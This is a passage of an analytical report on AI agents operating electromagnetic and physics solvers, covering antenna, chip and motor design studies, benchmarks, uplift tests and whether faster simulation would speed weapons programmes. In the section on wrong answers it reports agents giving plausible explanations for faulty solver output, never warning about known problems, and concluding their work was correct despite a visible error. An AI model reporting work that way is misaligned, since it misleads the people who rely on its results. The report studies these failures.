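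In their experience, only models released since early to mid-2026 can reliably keep up such a session for hours. *A flexible language model-assisted electronic design automation framework* (Sestito, Kontou and colleagues, 2026) describes an older way of working, in which a person and a chat model exchanged ten rounds of messages to design a patch antenna in ADS. The first round failed because of an error in the model's circuit file, and the antenna reached its reflection target only in the ninth. The final version radiated about 43% of its power, and its main beam pointed roughly 40 degrees to one side. It still met the request, which had specified only the frequency, the material and the reflection.

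### Antennas without a standard shape

A ready-made tool was available for Mair and Baumgarten's six-minute patch antenna, but their harder trials, published in November 2026, used two industry benchmark problems that have no such tool. In both, the task is to design a Wi-Fi antenna that fits in a pair of smart glasses and works at 2.4 GHz and from 5 to 7 GHz. One problem allows a space of 25 × 5 mm, and the other a flexible strip of about 15 × 3 mm. The measure of success is total efficiency, the share of the power supplied to the antenna that it emits as radio waves.

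For the larger space, the agent started with an inverted-F antenna, a common type in phones, and added a second piece of metal beside it. That version would have needed extra components to match it to the radio, so the agent switched to a short-circuited strip that receives its power across a gap. The strip covered both bands without extra components. The search took about two and a half hours and 50 simulations. Mair and Baumgarten then checked the result independently in Ansys HFSS and found average efficiencies of about 85% in the lower band and 77% in the upper one.

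The smaller space produced three designs, which they also checked in HFSS:

| Design | Time and simulations | Average efficiency at 2.4 GHz (lowest) | Average efficiency at 5–7 GHz (lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 hours, 74 | 69% (63%) | 72% (46%) |
| B | 7.5 hours, 46 | 53% (46%) | 78% (52%) |
| C | 2.5 hours, 23 | 66% (60%) | 76% (61%) |

Only design C stayed above 50% efficiency at every test frequency in both solvers. While working on it, the agent ran a simulation purely to find out why a branch of the antenna was not helping in the upper band. The branch affected an existing resonance instead of adding a new one, so the agent removed it and rearranged the antenna into a T shape. This is better evidence of design ability than the efficiency figures, because a script can improve those by changing dimensions, without finding out why a design fails or choosing a different shape.

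Cui and colleagues' antenna agent followed a fixed procedure in which a tree search proposed shapes and a statistical optimiser tuned them. It used about 800 simulations per design, compared with 23 for Mair and Baumgarten's Innsbruck agent, but Mair and Baumgarten do not claim an advantage. The two agents were solving different problems. Cui's team tested a wearable antenna next to a model of a human head, which absorbs radio waves and changes how an antenna resonates, while the Innsbruck glasses antennas were in free space.

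The team also declines to rank its three designs by time or number of simulations. Claude Opus 5.5 produced design A over three runs. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 produced B and C, and it was given A's efficiency curves as the result to beat. The solver package changed between runs, and B began with an easier target than C. The team did not repeat the runs under the same conditions, so some of the difference may be luck.

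Design A also had expert help. Between runs, the chair of an antenna industry committee remarked that the losses near 6.5 GHz did not come from a poor match between antenna and radio, and asked whether another resonance at 6 to 7 GHz might help. To test the idea, the agent first simulated the antenna with lossless materials, which changed the efficiency near 6.5 GHz by less than one percentage point. It also found no radiating pattern in the currents at those frequencies. It then added a grounded piece of metal that moved a resonance from above 8 GHz down to about 7 GHz.

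The agent handled the suggestion well, but a novice would not have known to make it. The later designs suggest that a newer model may need less help of this kind, although that model could already see from A's results where the difficulty was.

### A radio chip and an electric motor

The clearest claim about speed comes from *TACS-RF*, in which Liang and Nagulu (2026) of Northeastern University in the United States used Claude Opus 4.8 to design a transmitter chip for 240 to 251 GHz, a band suited to gas analysis and high-precision radar. The agent operated commercial programs for circuit simulation and layout checks, along with two electromagnetic solvers, one for the chip's small transformers and one for its antenna. Liang and Nagulu report that the design took less than a week, while a comparable manual design takes two to three months.

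The main bottleneck was the running time of the electromagnetic simulations, so most of the time saved seems to have come from reducing the human work between runs. Liang and Nagulu expect that a library of transformers simulated in advance would shorten the process further.

No human team designed the same chip for comparison, so the manual figure is an estimate. People also gave the agent a good deal of expert material to start with, including the specifications, published designs of similar chips, example transformer layouts, a library of transistor layouts and a step-by-step design guide. The guide required human approval at three points, and a human designer did the final assembly of the chip layout. The new chip's simulated output of about 3 to 4 milliwatts is close to that of the better of two earlier chips that the agent had as references, but nobody had yet made the new chip. An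 expert team might well save weeks this way, but a beginner could not have prepared the same starting material.

*A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization Using an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (Han, Yang and Kang, 2026) is a more carefully controlled study of magnetic design. Its agents tried to reduce iron loss, the energy that a motor's steel core turns into heat, in a permanent-magnet motor of the type found in electric cars. They used the magnetic solver Ansys Maxwell and ran on GPT-oss 20B, a small open-weight model hosted on the team's own computers.

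The language model helped most clearly with preparation. Only 28% of the first 100 motor shapes were usable. In many of the others, parts overlapped or stuck out of the rotor. The agent read the records of failed shapes and narrowed the ranges of the dimensions responsible. After three rounds, 84% of new shapes were usable.

The search itself combined the solver with a surrogate model made of five small neural networks. For a motor shape $x$, their average gives a predicted loss $\mu(x)$. The system also computes an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$, which grows when the five networks disagree. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the system accepts the prediction, and otherwise it runs the solver to get the true simulated value $y(x)$. After each round, the language model reconsiders the threshold using the ratio

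$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } |\mu(x) - y(x)|}{\text{average of } \sigma(x)},$$

taken over the shapes that the solver has just checked. A ratio above 1 means that the surrogate's errors are larger than its own estimate of them, so the system should trust it less.

In one run, the search found much better motors in a region where the surrogate had little training data. The surrogate's estimated uncertainty there was about 27 watts, but its actual error was about 110 watts, so $\rho$ rose to 4.08. The agent lowered the threshold, and solver runs increased from 3 in one round to 15 in the next.

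With a budget of 200 solver runs, this method reached an iron loss 44.4% lower than a search that used the solver alone. But a version controlled by a fixed threshold instead of a language model achieved a 43.7% reduction, so nearly all of the gain came from combining the solver with a surrogate. With only 100 solver runs, the agent-controlled version did 19.9% worse than the solver alone, because the surrogate had too little data and its uncertainty estimates were unreliable.

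Han and colleagues also tried a search that used only the surrogate, without going back to the solver. The predicted loss kept falling, but when they checked the chosen motors in the solver afterwards, the simulated loss had begun to rise. The study used a two-dimensional model at one speed and current. The motors exist only in simulation, as do the fusion capsules that Shachar and colleagues designed with MADA.

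*Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the solver company Flexcompute, describes agents that designed parts for chips that carry light. These parts included the radio-frequency electrodes of a modulator, a device that writes an electrical signal onto a light beam. Flexcompute reports state-of-the-art performance, but it sells the kind of software the agents used.

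### Scores on solver benchmarks

Benchmarks give many agents the same set of problems, so they are a better guide than single successes to how often an agent fails. Most of the 2026 benchmarks for physics solvers concern fluids, heat and structures, and the results vary widely with the solver and how the answers are marked.

Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested four general coding agents on several simulation benchmarks. Their best agent, with Claude Opus 4.6, solved 96.4% of the 110 problems in FoamBench, which uses the free fluid solver OpenFOAM. On FEABench, which uses the commercial multiphysics program COMSOL, it solved only 5 of 15, as did GPT-5.5. Both benchmarks compare answers with a reference solution, and FEABench requires the requested number to be within 10% of the reference value.

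FoamBench is probably the easier of the two, partly because its problems are adapted from OpenFOAM's own tutorials. The agent scored 96.4% when it had to read the relevant tutorial first and 80.9% without any tutorials. Trial and error mattered even more. The agent solved 71.8% of the problems with at most two calls to the program per problem, and it reached the full score with up to ten.

An agent is therefore likely to do better with a solver that has many public examples than with a restricted government code. Someone with access to the code could narrow the gap by giving the agent the manuals, much as Heinrichs and colleagues gave theirs two short scripting guides. Shi and Zhang did not test solvers with little public documentation, and each of their scores comes from a single run.

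The software tools given to a model can also make a large difference. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 179 of 200 problems in the simulation package MOOSE when it had tools for looking up documentation and checking input files. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model running on local machines, solved 153. Without the tools, both models failed almost completely.

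Designing a component is harder than setting up a simulation that somebody has already described. *VortexChat* (2026) presents an agent that designs light-guiding chip components, which obey Maxwell's equations, as antennas do. In 71% of the tasks in a benchmark its developers wrote, the agent produced a component that met all its targets for efficiency, purity of the light pattern and bandwidth.

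Open-ended research is even harder for agents. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks that each required an agent to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. None of the 26 combinations of model and settings passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or about 27%. The main weaknesses were careless reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, more than gaps in physics knowledge or failures to carry out the work.

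These results fit the antenna experiments fairly well. Agents are good at operating a documented program and fixing runs that return errors. They are less reliable at judging whether an answer makes sense or deciding which idea to try next. None of the benchmarks measures how often an agent's antenna design works once it is built.

### Wrong answers that look right

An agent can easily tell that something is wrong when a solver crashes, but a faulty simulation can also finish normally and produce smooth, believable fields. In one of Mair and Baumgarten's earlier runs, defects in the solver produced misleading results, and the agent gave a plausible physical explanation for them instead of suspecting the solver. The team discovered the problem only by simulating the same antenna in a different solver.

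Errors of this kind are common in other fields. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a study of agents doing astrophysics, found that they mostly failed by producing believable but incorrect results and never volunteered a warning about known problems in their output. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) gives an example in which the code ran and produced smooth temperature fields, but the predicted stresses were wrong by a factor of three. The time step had violated a stability limit related to the one that restricts time-stepping electromagnetic solvers.

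Grading a simulation by whether it runs overstates an agent's ability. In some of Shi and Zhang's FoamBench tests, scores based on a language model's judgment of whether the code had run properly differed by about 20 percentage points from scores based on a strict comparison of the computed fields.

Automatic checks can catch many of these errors. The Judge Agent study tested AI-written simulation code on 134 problems from 12 fields. A second agent that applied standard mathematical checks reduced the share of undetected failures from 42% to 1.5%. The checks look for faults such as an unstable time step or a result that changes on a finer grid.

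Checks are less effective when the agent has misunderstood the request. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) studied agents that build computer models of factories. Of 243 attempts, 30 produced a model that ran but gave a wrong answer. Eight checks on the model's behaviour caught 16 of these, but missed the errors that came from misreading the specification. In half of the 30, the agent stopped the machines for the operator's break but not the operator, so the break counted as working time. An agent designing an antenna could similarly simulate the right shape with the wrong material, and the solver would run without reporting an error.

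An agent may also dismiss a warning it has seen. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) analysed 168 runs in which agents used scientific software, including the flow solver Ansys Fluent. In nine, the agent chose a wrong setting or read out the wrong quantity. In two others, a check or the screen showed an error, but the agent concluded that its work was correct. The study recommends that agents treat a physically impossible value, such as zero drag on a blunt object, as evidence of a mistake in the setup.

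A second solver is a good way to catch faults in the first, and Mair and Baumgarten used one for every glasses antenna. But it can't reveal an error that both models share. If the agent gives both solvers the same idealised junction or the same incorrect material data, their results will match each other but not the finished board.

Building and measuring an agent's antenna would show whether the design works, and researchers have already done this for antennas designed by another kind of AI. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) used a specialised neural network to generate antennas made of small metal squares. The team built several, including three for 6 GHz, and measured their reflection and radiation patterns with a reference antenna. An agent's antenna would be no harder to test, so such measurements are lacking more because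 the work is new than because of any technical obstacle.

These errors probably limit novices more than experts. An engineering company has experienced staff, a second solver and a laboratory, and can reject a bad design before spending much on it. Someone without these may build a device that does not work and not know whether the design or the workmanship was at fault.

### How to measure uplift

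A high score for an agent does not by itself show uplift. If a user could have bought a suitable antenna or copied the design from a textbook, the agent has added little.

The closest model for a test of uplift comes from biology, where there is a similar worry that AI agents might be able to run specialised design software that normally needs an expert. RAND, an American research organisation, studied seven AI models in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026). The study tested whether agents could choose the right program for a task and whether they could then operate it.

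Sixty-one questions tested the choice of program, each asked both with and without a list of possible answers. Many models scored around 80% when a question simply described what a program should do. Scores were mostly between 30% and 70% on a separate set that described a realistic project, partly because some models refused to answer.

The operation tasks required the agents to run two programs, one that predicts how mutations help a virus escape immunity and one that designs proteins. Each agent attempted every version of a task ten times. The versions contained increasing amounts of biological detail to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. The main scores depended on fixed criteria, such as whether the agent had used the necessary functions and whether the output met the stated limits. This is better than asking another language model whether the work looks right.

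Most agents that attempted the tasks could do them, but not every time. Many failures came from a single mistake that a person watching might have corrected. Adding biological detail to the prompts did not reliably help, and on one protein task the agents did worse with more detailed prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused so many of the tasks involving viral proteins that Lee and colleagues could not properly assess their ability. A low score on such a test may therefore reflect a model's safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

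The study had no human comparison group, which Lee and colleagues identify as future work, so it shows that agents can complete the first steps of using the software but not how much they would help a person. It also did not test whether the designed proteins would function. The antenna experiments have the same two limitations, and they lack the repeated attempts that make RAND's results more informative.

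A test with electromagnetic solvers could keep RAND's fixed scoring, repeated attempts and range of models, and add human participants. Researchers could recruit novices and experienced engineers and randomly give half of each group an AI agent, while everyone had the same solver, manuals and deadline. The tasks could range from designing a standard patch antenna to designing an antenna for glasses and a motor. Researchers would check every design with a second solver, and a laboratory would build and measure at least a sample of the designs.

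The uplift in ability is $P_1 - P_0$, where $P_1$ is the share of people who produce a working design with the agent and $P_0$ is the share who do so without it. Evaluators should report uplift separately for novices and experts because the two results bear on different arguments. The case for withholding help from strangers is strongest if novices gain a lot, because more people could then design such hardware. The case for defence use depends on whether experts gain, mainly in speed.

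Speed is easy to exaggerate if the test counts only design time. Suppose each attempt takes $t$ hours to design and $c$ hours to build and measure, and works with probability $p$. If a team keeps trying until one works, and each attempt has the same chance, the expected time is

$$T = \frac{t + c}{p}.$$

Suppose a hypothetical team needs 40 hours to design an antenna and 80 hours to build and measure it, and 80% of its designs work. Its expected time to a working antenna is 120 / 0.8 = 150 hours. An agent that cuts the design work to two hours with the same reliability reduces the expected time to about 103 hours. If only 40% of the agent's designs work, the expected time rises to 205 hours, which is longer than the team would take without the agent. A two-hour design time is therefore little evidence of how long it takes to get a working antenna if the design hasn't been built and measured.

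The test could use civilian devices instead of weapons, which would avoid creating dangerous designs and give the models less reason to refuse. The results should apply best to military antennas that closely resemble civilian ones, and least well to devices with few published examples, where agents have less to learn from and users have fewer ways to notice a mistake.

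## Whether faster simulation shortens weapons programmes

An agent that designs a good antenna in two hours has finished one task in a programme that may last more than a decade. Sceptics accept that simulation can become much faster, but they doubt this will shorten weapons programmes much, because they think most of the time goes into developing materials and new technology, testing hardware, setting up production, and waiting for money or approval.

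The US Air Force had hoped that digital design would save time and money, but in May 2023 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called its promise "over-hyped". He said digital design was very efficient compared with moving piles of documents around, but did not tell engineers how a design unlike any earlier one would behave. "You end up having to do testing just as we always had," he told reporters, according to Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023).

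### How much time faster simulation can save

Suppose that design simulation takes up a share $p$ of a programme lasting $T$ years. If simulation becomes $s$ times faster and nothing else changes, the new duration is

$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(1 - p + \frac{p}{s}\right).$$

Computer scientists use the same rule, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

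If simulation takes up a fifth of a 12-year programme ($p = 0.2$), it accounts for 2.4 years and everything else for 9.6. Making simulation ten times faster cuts the 2.4 years to 0.24 and the whole programme to 9.84. Even if every simulation were instantaneous, the programme would still take 9.6 years.

| Share of the programme spent on simulation | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
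|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.7 years | 11.46 years | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 10.8 years | 9.84 years | 9.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 6.6 years | 6 years |

All three shares are assumptions. If simulation takes half of the programme, a tenfold speed-up saves more than five years, and the sceptics are wrong. If it takes a twentieth, the same speed-up saves about six months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about $p$, the share of the programme that simulation takes, and much less about the speed of the agents or solvers.

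Simulation's share of programme time should include only the time when the rest of the programme is waiting for simulation results. If engineers run simulations while a factory is being built, finishing them early does not bring the first delivery forward.

### What delays American programmes

The 12 years in the example come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO measures the time from a programme's start to its initial operational capability, when some units have the new system and can operate and maintain it. Across the Pentagon's largest programmes, the expected average has risen to just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had already reached this point took 11 years on average, and 17 others were expected to take about 12.4. The true average is probably higher, because six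 programmes had no new dates after long delays.

These averages cover very large projects such as submarines and bombers, and they don't show how much time went into simulation. But GAO reports why individual programmes are late, and three of those programmes involve radar or jamming.

| Programme | Delay | Main reasons officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| New radar for the B-52 bomber | Start of production nearly 31 months late | Long waits for radars, late laboratory components, underestimated installation work |
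| Low-band jamming pod for Navy aircraft | Almost four years before development began, and perhaps a decade more | Legal challenges to the contract award, then a lack of money |
| Mid-band jamming pod for the same aircraft | Decision on full production four months late | Operational testing took longer to finish than expected |

The B-52 radar is the most useful case because the Air Force chose a mature design that some fighters already use. The programme fell more than two years behind even though there was little new radar to design, and the Air Force dropped five of the 25 radar capabilities it had planned to integrate. A faster electromagnetic solver would not have delivered the radars or the laboratory components any sooner.

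The low-band jammer supports the sceptics' case even more strongly, because its problems included a contract dispute and lost funding, which an agent can't fix. The Navy cancelled the original contract after the legal challenges, reopened discussions with both bidders and awarded a new one. Meanwhile, it moved some of the programme's money to higher priorities. Faster simulation might help with some of the remaining technical work, which includes maturing the programme's technologies and making the pods more reliable.

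Immature technology is also a common problem. The Pentagon has a faster route for projects it intends to complete within five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technologies. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature ones and reached full production within five years. GAO generally considers a technology mature only once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, so simulation alone cannot meet that standard. Moving up even one level on the maturity scale can take several years.

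GAO does, however, recommend that programmes build digital twins, virtual models of a whole system that update automatically with data from the real one, because they can reveal design flaws early and reduce costly changes. Only four of the 48 programmes it examined were developing or planning a twin that met its standard. The record of how long programmes take therefore comes mostly from programmes that have not fully adopted these tools, and is weaker evidence of how long they would take with full adoption.

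### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk, a training jet for fighter pilots, is a more direct test because Boeing promoted it as a success of digital engineering. The Air Force awarded Boeing a $9.2 billion contract in 2018 for 351 aircraft, 46 simulators and support. Boeing's *T-7A Red Hawk cleared for low-rate initial production* (2026) says the aircraft went from firm concept to first flight in 36 months. NTSA (2023), a training and simulation industry association, reported company figures showing that the T-7A had 75% better first-time engineering quality than traditional programmes, took 80% fewer hours to assemble and needed half the time for software development and verification.

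Those figures describe the early stages and the factory, but most of the delay came afterwards. According to *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the Air Force originally had until December 2023 to approve limited production, but approval came only in 2026. The decision on full production, once due by September 2025, has slipped to the 2029 fiscal year, which begins in October 2028.

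The emergency escape system caused much of the trouble because the original design did not meet the Air Force's minimum safety requirements. Engineers test these systems by ejecting dummies from a cockpit section that travels along a track at high speed. Defense One reported that more than 15 months passed between a test in late 2021 and the next successful one in February 2023. By the time of DOT&E's report, the Air Force had completed 17 of 22 planned dynamic tests.

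GAO's 2026 assessment attributes the latest delays in flight testing mainly to extra engineering analysis, software that took longer than expected, and aircraft that were unavailable because of maintenance staffing problems and missing spare parts. AI agents might well speed up the analysis and the software, but they would not supply mechanics or spare parts.

The early speed may also have been less valuable than it appeared. Boeing's two prototypes differ so much from the later test aircraft that DOT&E will not use the prototypes' data in its final evaluation. Boeing credits a "digital thread", but GAO reports that the programme has a digital model and does not plan a digital thread or a digital twin. GAO uses "digital thread" to mean a system that gives everyone involved current data throughout an aircraft's life. A supporter of digital design could fairly say that the T-7A did not use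 the full method.

Money and contracts mattered too. Boeing bid too low for the work and had reported losses of more than $1 billion by 2023. Two sources told Breaking Defense (2026) that the government's failure to hold the company to its contract had caused delays and extra costs. Breaking Defense's *‘High risk’ sustainment* (2026), which covers a dispute over data rights, reports that an internal Air Force document from March 2026 rated the aircraft's long-term upkeep as "high risk". Detailed digital models are of limited use to an air force without rights to the data in them.

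The T-7A programme reached its first flight quickly but still delivered years late. This doesn't prove that digital design saved no time, because nobody built the same aircraft without it.

### The railgun

The US Navy's railgun is a more relevant example because it is an electromagnetic weapon. The Navy began developing it in 2005 and started evaluating prototypes from two companies in 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021), the Navy had spent $954.6 million on the gun and another $141.9 million on its projectile by 2021. Other accounts put the total at about $500 million, but the higher figures come from a Navy briefing.

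In 2021 the Navy announced that it would stop work on its railgun at the end of the year. It cited limited money, difficulty integrating the gun with ships' combat systems, and the prospect of better results from other weapons. It wanted to put the resources into priorities such as hypersonic missiles, directed energy and electronic warfare.

NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, instead attributes the decision to short barrel life and a low rate of fire, which the Navy's statement did not mention. The two explanations are compatible, since a gun that wears out quickly is harder to justify in a tight budget. An electromagnetic solver can calculate the force on a railgun's projectile, but barrel wear also depends on heat, friction and damage that builds up with each shot. Engineers have to fire the gun repeatedly to find out how long the barrel lasts.

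The projectile's history counts just as much against the claim that faster design means faster delivery. The Navy realised that it could also fire the guided projectile from the ordinary guns already on its cruisers and destroyers. The Congressional Research Service said the projectile could therefore spread rapidly through the fleet once it was developed. But the Navy ended that research too, saving $5.9 million.

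China continued to develop railguns, and Kazianis (2026) writes in *China Bolted an Electromagnetic Railgun to the Bow of a Type 072III* that its navy fitted one to a landing ship in December 2017. He adds that Chinese researchers claim to have fired 120 consecutive shots without a failure, while an American gun needed a new barrel after about two dozen. The article is a commentary and the 120-shot claim comes from the developers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

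Chen (2026) reported in the *South China Morning Post* in June that a team at the North University of China had fired a prototype guided projectile from a railgun, and that it survived and recorded the journey. If both accounts are right, Chinese engineers were still proving, more than eight years after the gun went to sea, that guidance electronics could survive a launch. Their progress seems to have come more from continued funding and repeated firing tests than from any sudden gain in design speed. Neither article describes AI agents as part of the work.

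### Surrogate models on unfamiliar designs

Surrogate models offer by far the largest speed-ups. GovExec's *The right roadmap to defense innovation in space*, an opinion article by a researcher who has worked on physics AI for more than a decade, claims that they can cut a six-to-eight-hour simulation to about a second. For a seven-hour simulation, that is about 25,000 times faster. In the 12-year example with $p = 0.2$, increasing the speed-up from 10 times to 25,000 times saves less than three additional months.

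The speed also depends on how often engineers trust the answer. If they check a share $q$ of the designs with a full solver, the overall speed-up becomes

$$s_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{q + 1/s}.$$

If engineers check one design in ten with a full simulation, the speed-up from using a surrogate model falls from 25,000 times to just under ten times. That figure excludes the simulations they must run beforehand to train the surrogate.

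How much checking surrogate models need depends on how closely a new design resembles their training data. Dan Turner of Sandia National Laboratories gave Tegler the example of winglets, the upturned tips on aircraft wings. Aerospace companies may have decades of data on winglets, so a surrogate could probably predict a new variation very accurately. For a design outside the range of the data, Turner said that an error of about 4% would be "astounding", apparently meaning impressively small. He suggested asking how far a design is from the original data whenever someone quotes an error rate.

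The GovExec article, although enthusiastic, similarly concedes that there will never be enough real-world data to cover every relevant situation, and that training on observed data alone severely limits how widely a model applies. It proposes building physical laws into the model's structure and describes this as the next step for the field.

Engineers can't always avoid unfamiliar designs. In Han and colleagues' study, the best motors were in a region with little training data. A military project is most likely to need a new weapon when existing designs are inadequate, which is also when a surrogate has the least relevant data. Another difficulty, Erica Briscoe of DARPA told Tegler, is that a complex system has a nearly infinite number of possible designs, so it is hard to claim that any of them is the best. Surrogates therefore suit a new version of a familiar antenna or motor much better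 than a weapon with few predecessors.

### Where faster design could matter more

One good reply from supporters to the sceptics is that the formula treats everything except simulation as fixed, although better simulation can also prevent later failures. In the programme to give the B-52 new engines, for example, testing revealed that air was flowing unevenly into the engines, and the team had to redesign the inlets, which contributed to a delay of nearly two years. Officials said that computer models, confirmed by wind tunnel results, gave them confidence in the new inlet.

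Suppose that failed tests and redesign take up another 20% of the 12-year programme, and that better simulation halves this time as well as running ten times faster. The duration then falls from 9.84 years to

$$12 \times (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.02) = 8.64 \text{ years}.$$

Avoiding failures saves an extra 1.2 years here, five times the saving from instantaneous simulation. Faulty designs from an agent would add time to the programme.

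Agents might also help with the analysis and paperwork around tests. The US Air Force's new presidential aircraft needs 80 certification plans to show that it is safe to fly, and the service had approved only seven by October 2025. An agent could draft such plans, compare test results with predictions and look for missing evidence. If this work takes 10% of a 12-year programme and agents halve it, the saving is about seven months. But officials still have to read the documents and accept responsibility for them, so faster drafting could shift the delay from drafting to review.

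#### Systems that change through software

Software controls much of what a modern radar or jammer does, but the sceptics' examples mostly involve new hardware. A software update can change the signals the equipment sends, how it searches for targets and how it interprets the signals it receives, without a new antenna. In a contest between radars and jammers, an update that arrives within weeks could matter more than new equipment that arrives in ten years.

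LTAMDS, the US Army radar that will replace the one in the Patriot air defence system, gets new capabilities and fixes through continuous software updates. The Army has placed two of the radars on Guam, where soldiers report on how they use them, and the programme team uses data from those radars in simulations before testing on a firing range. Even so, the Army does not expect the radar to reach initial operational capability until the second half of 2027, nearly four years after the prototyping effort ended.

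Software problems also delay weapons programmes. The StormBreaker guided bomb is already in use on one Navy fighter, but its introduction on the F-35 is two years late and may slip by two more because of problems with that aircraft's software. The B-52 radar's software is late too.

The software argument also applies more to coding agents than to electromagnetic solvers. If the antenna does not change, engineers can often reuse earlier field calculations. They need new ones when an update takes the antenna outside the conditions already simulated, such as at different frequencies or with its beam steered to wider angles. Refusing an agent access to a solver would therefore do little to slow many radar and jammer updates.

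#### Groups outside formal procurement

GAO's averages are also a poor guide to how long a small company or an armed group would take to build equipment for its own use. Such a group does not have to wait for Congress to approve a budget or face lawsuits from losing bidders. It may accept equipment that fails often or endangers its own users, so it can skip much of the testing that delayed the T-7A.

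Design could then take up a larger share of the work. If simulation took up half of a one-year project, making it ten times faster would shorten the project to about six and a half months. The one-half figure is also an assumption. A group without experienced staff or a laboratory may spend longer building, measuring and correcting its equipment, which would reduce simulation's share of the project.

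Faster simulation matters most for simple equipment that resembles civilian products, because a group can buy the components and learn from published designs. It matters much less for equipment that needs rare materials, very large power supplies or precise manufacturing.

#### Which argument fits which system

| Kind of system | What is likely to take most time | Likely effect of faster simulation on delivery |
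|---|---|---|
| New radar or jammer for a major aircraft or ship | Contracts, integration, production and testing | Small, unless it prevents a late redesign |
| Existing radar or jammer with replaceable software | Writing and testing the software | Small, although coding agents could help a good deal |
| Simple antenna or jammer built outside formal procurement | Design, assembly and measurement | Possibly large |
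| New version of a familiar motor or antenna | Production and testing | Moderate for the part, small for the vehicle that carries it |
| Railgun | Barrel life, integration and funding | Small |
| High-power microwave weapon | Probably power supply, integration and testing | Uncertain, and greatest for the antenna |

The entries are judgements based on the programmes above. The entry for microwave weapons is the least certain because none of those programmes is building such a weapon. A microwave weapon's antenna may resemble civilian designs closely enough for agents to help, but a team would still have to test the complete weapon against real electronics. The effect on delivery would depend on whether the antenna or another part was delaying the project.

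## Whether military work can be told apart from civilian engineering

An AI company, a solver vendor or an export official can refuse to help with a weapon only after recognising it as one. A solver's input file doesn't include the design's purpose, and civilian and military equipment are becoming more alike. Some phone masts, for example, can now work as radars. The physics of a design is therefore a poor guide to whether it is military. Facts about the user and the rest of the project are a better guide, but they are harder to obtain and easy to misread.

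### A phone mast that works as a radar

A radar sends out a radio signal and measures how long the echo takes to return. If the delay is $\tau$, the object is at distance $R = c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and we divide by two because the signal travels out and back. Phone masts also send out radio waves, which bounce off cars, buildings and drones, but until recently operators had little use for the echoes.

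Saifullin, Ahmed and Alouini (2026), in *Real-Time Symbol-Domain OFDM Radar in an OpenAirInterface 5G Base Station*, describe a working radar that they built inside a 5G base station at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. They used open-source base station software and a general-purpose laboratory radio, and they left the phone signal unchanged. That signal carries users' data, which varies unpredictably and would normally scramble an echo. But the station has a record of exactly what it sent, so it can divide the data out:

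$$H \approx \frac{Y}{X}$$

Here $X$ is the value the station sent on one narrow frequency at one moment, $Y$ is the value it received, and $H$ is the combined effect of everything the signal bounced off. A phone makes a similar calculation to correct distortion in the signals it receives. The radar repeats the division across many frequencies to work out distances. It then takes 64 snapshots over 160 milliseconds and subtracts their average, which removes walls and other stationary objects and leaves whatever moved.

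The smallest separation in distance that such a radar can distinguish depends on its bandwidth $B$:

$$\Delta R = \frac{c}{2B}$$

A bandwidth of 58.29 MHz gives a range resolution of 2.57 metres. Saifullin and colleagues took their main measurements in a test mode that filled the whole band, with no phone connected. When they connected a commercial phone, the radar's bandwidth varied with the phone traffic, but they found no measurable loss of download speed. The system covers about 300 metres, far less than a military air defence radar.

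AT&T and the equipment maker Ericsson demonstrated a larger version near a stadium in Texas during the 2026 World Cup. Fierce Network's *ISAC POC targets public safety use cases with drone defense* (2026) reports that three phone towers tracked drones flying at 300 to 400 feet, and that the companies claimed a detection range of up to 6 km. Ericsson said the towers needed no standalone sensing equipment, according to TelecomTV's *AT&T, Ericsson demo 5G network sensing*. They did need more computing power, which Fierce Network describes as three added servers for the sensor data and a fourth for the AI model that analysed it.

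*Evaluation of gNB Monostatic Sensing for UAV Use Case* (2026) tests how well ordinary phone networks could detect drones using the existing 5G signal and a reference signal already in the phone standards. It presents these networks as a complement to dedicated radar because their equipment and radio spectrum are already in place.

The same masts could protect a stadium or an air base. Ericsson lists defence among the uses, according to Microwave Journal, and an AT&T executive told Fierce Network that US federal agencies were helping with the research. In the Texas demonstration, the radar function came from software and servers added to existing radio equipment, so someone reviewing every simulation of the original antennas would have found only a phone mast.

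Phone masts and military radars share components too. Gallium nitride chips can handle higher temperatures, voltages and frequencies than silicon chips. *Mineral Monopoly*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States and its allies are putting them into radars for the F-35 fighter and the Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems, while phone companies use them in 5G masts. Many of the US military's main suppliers of these chips also depend on civilian sales. An order for the chips, or a simulation of an amplifier that uses them, is therefore weak evidence of military work.

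Some requirements, such as resistance to deliberate jamming, are more typical of military systems. But high power and long range are not enough to identify a military radar, because weather and air traffic radars need them too.

### Signals outside the physics

A user's stated purpose is the easiest signal to read, but users can leave it out, and some may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. Most of its thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An engineer at a small subcontractor could likewise describe an antenna honestly without knowing what the customer will attach it to.

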